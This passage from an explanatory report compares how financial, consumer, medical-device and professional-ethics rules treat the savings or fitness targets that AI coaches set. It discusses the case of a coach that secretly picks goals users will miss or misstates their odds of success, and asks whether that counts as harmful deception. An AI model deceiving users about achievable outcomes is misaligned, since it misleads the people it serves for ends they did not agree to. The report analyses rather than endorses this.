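The SEC is more lenient towards interactive tools that show investors the likelihood of different outcomes. It doesn't count these as hypothetical performance if the adviser explains how the tool works and its limits. A coach that said "people who save at this rate reach $50,000 in about one case in five" could comply with this rule more easily than one that advertised only a target return.

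None of this covers targets for saving from wages, and general consumer law fills only part of the gap. In the case against the savings app Digit over overdrafts, for example, the app's guarantee that there wouldn't be any was central. Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, goes further by requiring financial firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. A regulated firm would be causing foreseeable harm if its coach told customers to save $1,000 a month when the firm's own records showed that they could spare only $600, whether or not it had promised them anything.

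### Wellness products and medical devices

Health regulators mostly ask what a product is for. American law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Under its wellness products policy, updated in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also leaves alone low-risk products that help people manage their weight or get fitter. European law similarly excludes lifestyle and wellbeing software.

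A walking app that makes no medical claims can propose 10,000 steps, or 30,000, without showing a regulator that the target works. If its maker offers it as a treatment for obesity or as rehabilitation after a heart attack, it will probably need to meet the rules for medical devices. The company then has to manage the risks of using the product, including the risk of an overambitious target. Because it is usually a claim about disease that makes these rules apply, companies have a reason to avoid medical claims even when many of their users are ill.

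The table compares how these rules treat a forecast and a target with the same number in it.

| Rule | "You will get there" | "Aim for it" |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Covered if it is deceptive and likely to cause significant harm | The same |
| Consumer law | Covered if it misleads people about a product | Covered if it implies a promise or hides something that affects their decision |
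| SEC rule on investment adverts | Covered | Covered for returns, but not for amounts saved |
| UK Consumer Duty | Covered | Covered if the firm is regulated |
| Medical device rules | Covered if the product is for treating disease | The same |

### What human professionals owe their clients

Financial planners have the clearest rule on unrealistic goals. CFP Board, which certifies planners in the US, requires them to help clients choose goals using reasonable assumptions about things like inflation and investment returns. If planners believe a client's chosen goal is unrealistic, they must discuss that with the client. The client can then keep the goal, but the planner can't skip the discussion just because the goal is motivating.

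CFP Board wrote this rule for unrealistic goals that come from the client, not for ones that planners propose on purpose. But it would be strange if planners had to discuss a client's unrealistic goal and could keep quiet about their own. Planners also have to put the client's interests first when they give financial advice, and they can't leave out facts if that would make their statements misleading.

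Life and business coaches have looser rules about how difficult goals can be. The International Coaching Federation, their largest professional body, expects coaches to agree with clients at the start on how the coaching will work and to be truthful about what it can offer. Its list of skills includes designing goals with the client and supporting the client's autonomy in doing so. A coach who secretly chose targets for the client to miss would struggle to meet these standards, but they don't stop a client and coach from openly agreeing on a wildly ambitious goal.

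Personal trainers' codes focus on safety. The American Council on Exercise asks its trainers to give safe and effective instruction and to refer clients to medical professionals when necessary. Advice on realistic goals comes mainly from training courses, which often teach that goals should be "SMART", an acronym in which the A usually stands for "achievable" or "attainable". When trainers ask for written consent, it usually covers the physical risks of exercise, so a client might sign a form about the danger of a heart attack without being told how likely they are to reach their goal.

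A placebo may work less well when patients know they are getting it. The American Medical Association allows a doctor to use one if the patient has agreed in general terms that this may happen. The doctor doesn't have to say which treatment is the placebo or when the patient will get it, but can't skip the general consent on the grounds that the placebo will help. A coach would be following the same principle if it warned users that some of its targets would be nearly impossible, without saying which.

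The American Psychological Association lets psychologists deceive research participants only if the study is valuable enough to justify the deception and can't be done effectively without it. They can't deceive people about anything likely to cause pain or severe distress, and they must explain the deception as soon as they feasibly can, preferably when the person finishes taking part. A psychologist who falsely told half the walkers in a study that most people like them reach 10,000 steps would have to tell them the truth afterwards. A company that tested the same message on its customers might have no such duty, unless a psychologist ran the test or consumer law applied.

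These codes bind people, not software. CFP Board can revoke a planner's certification, but AI coaches aren't certified. A planner who passes on an AI coach's savings target must still tell the client if it looks unrealistic, while a company that sends the same target directly to the client has no equivalent code.
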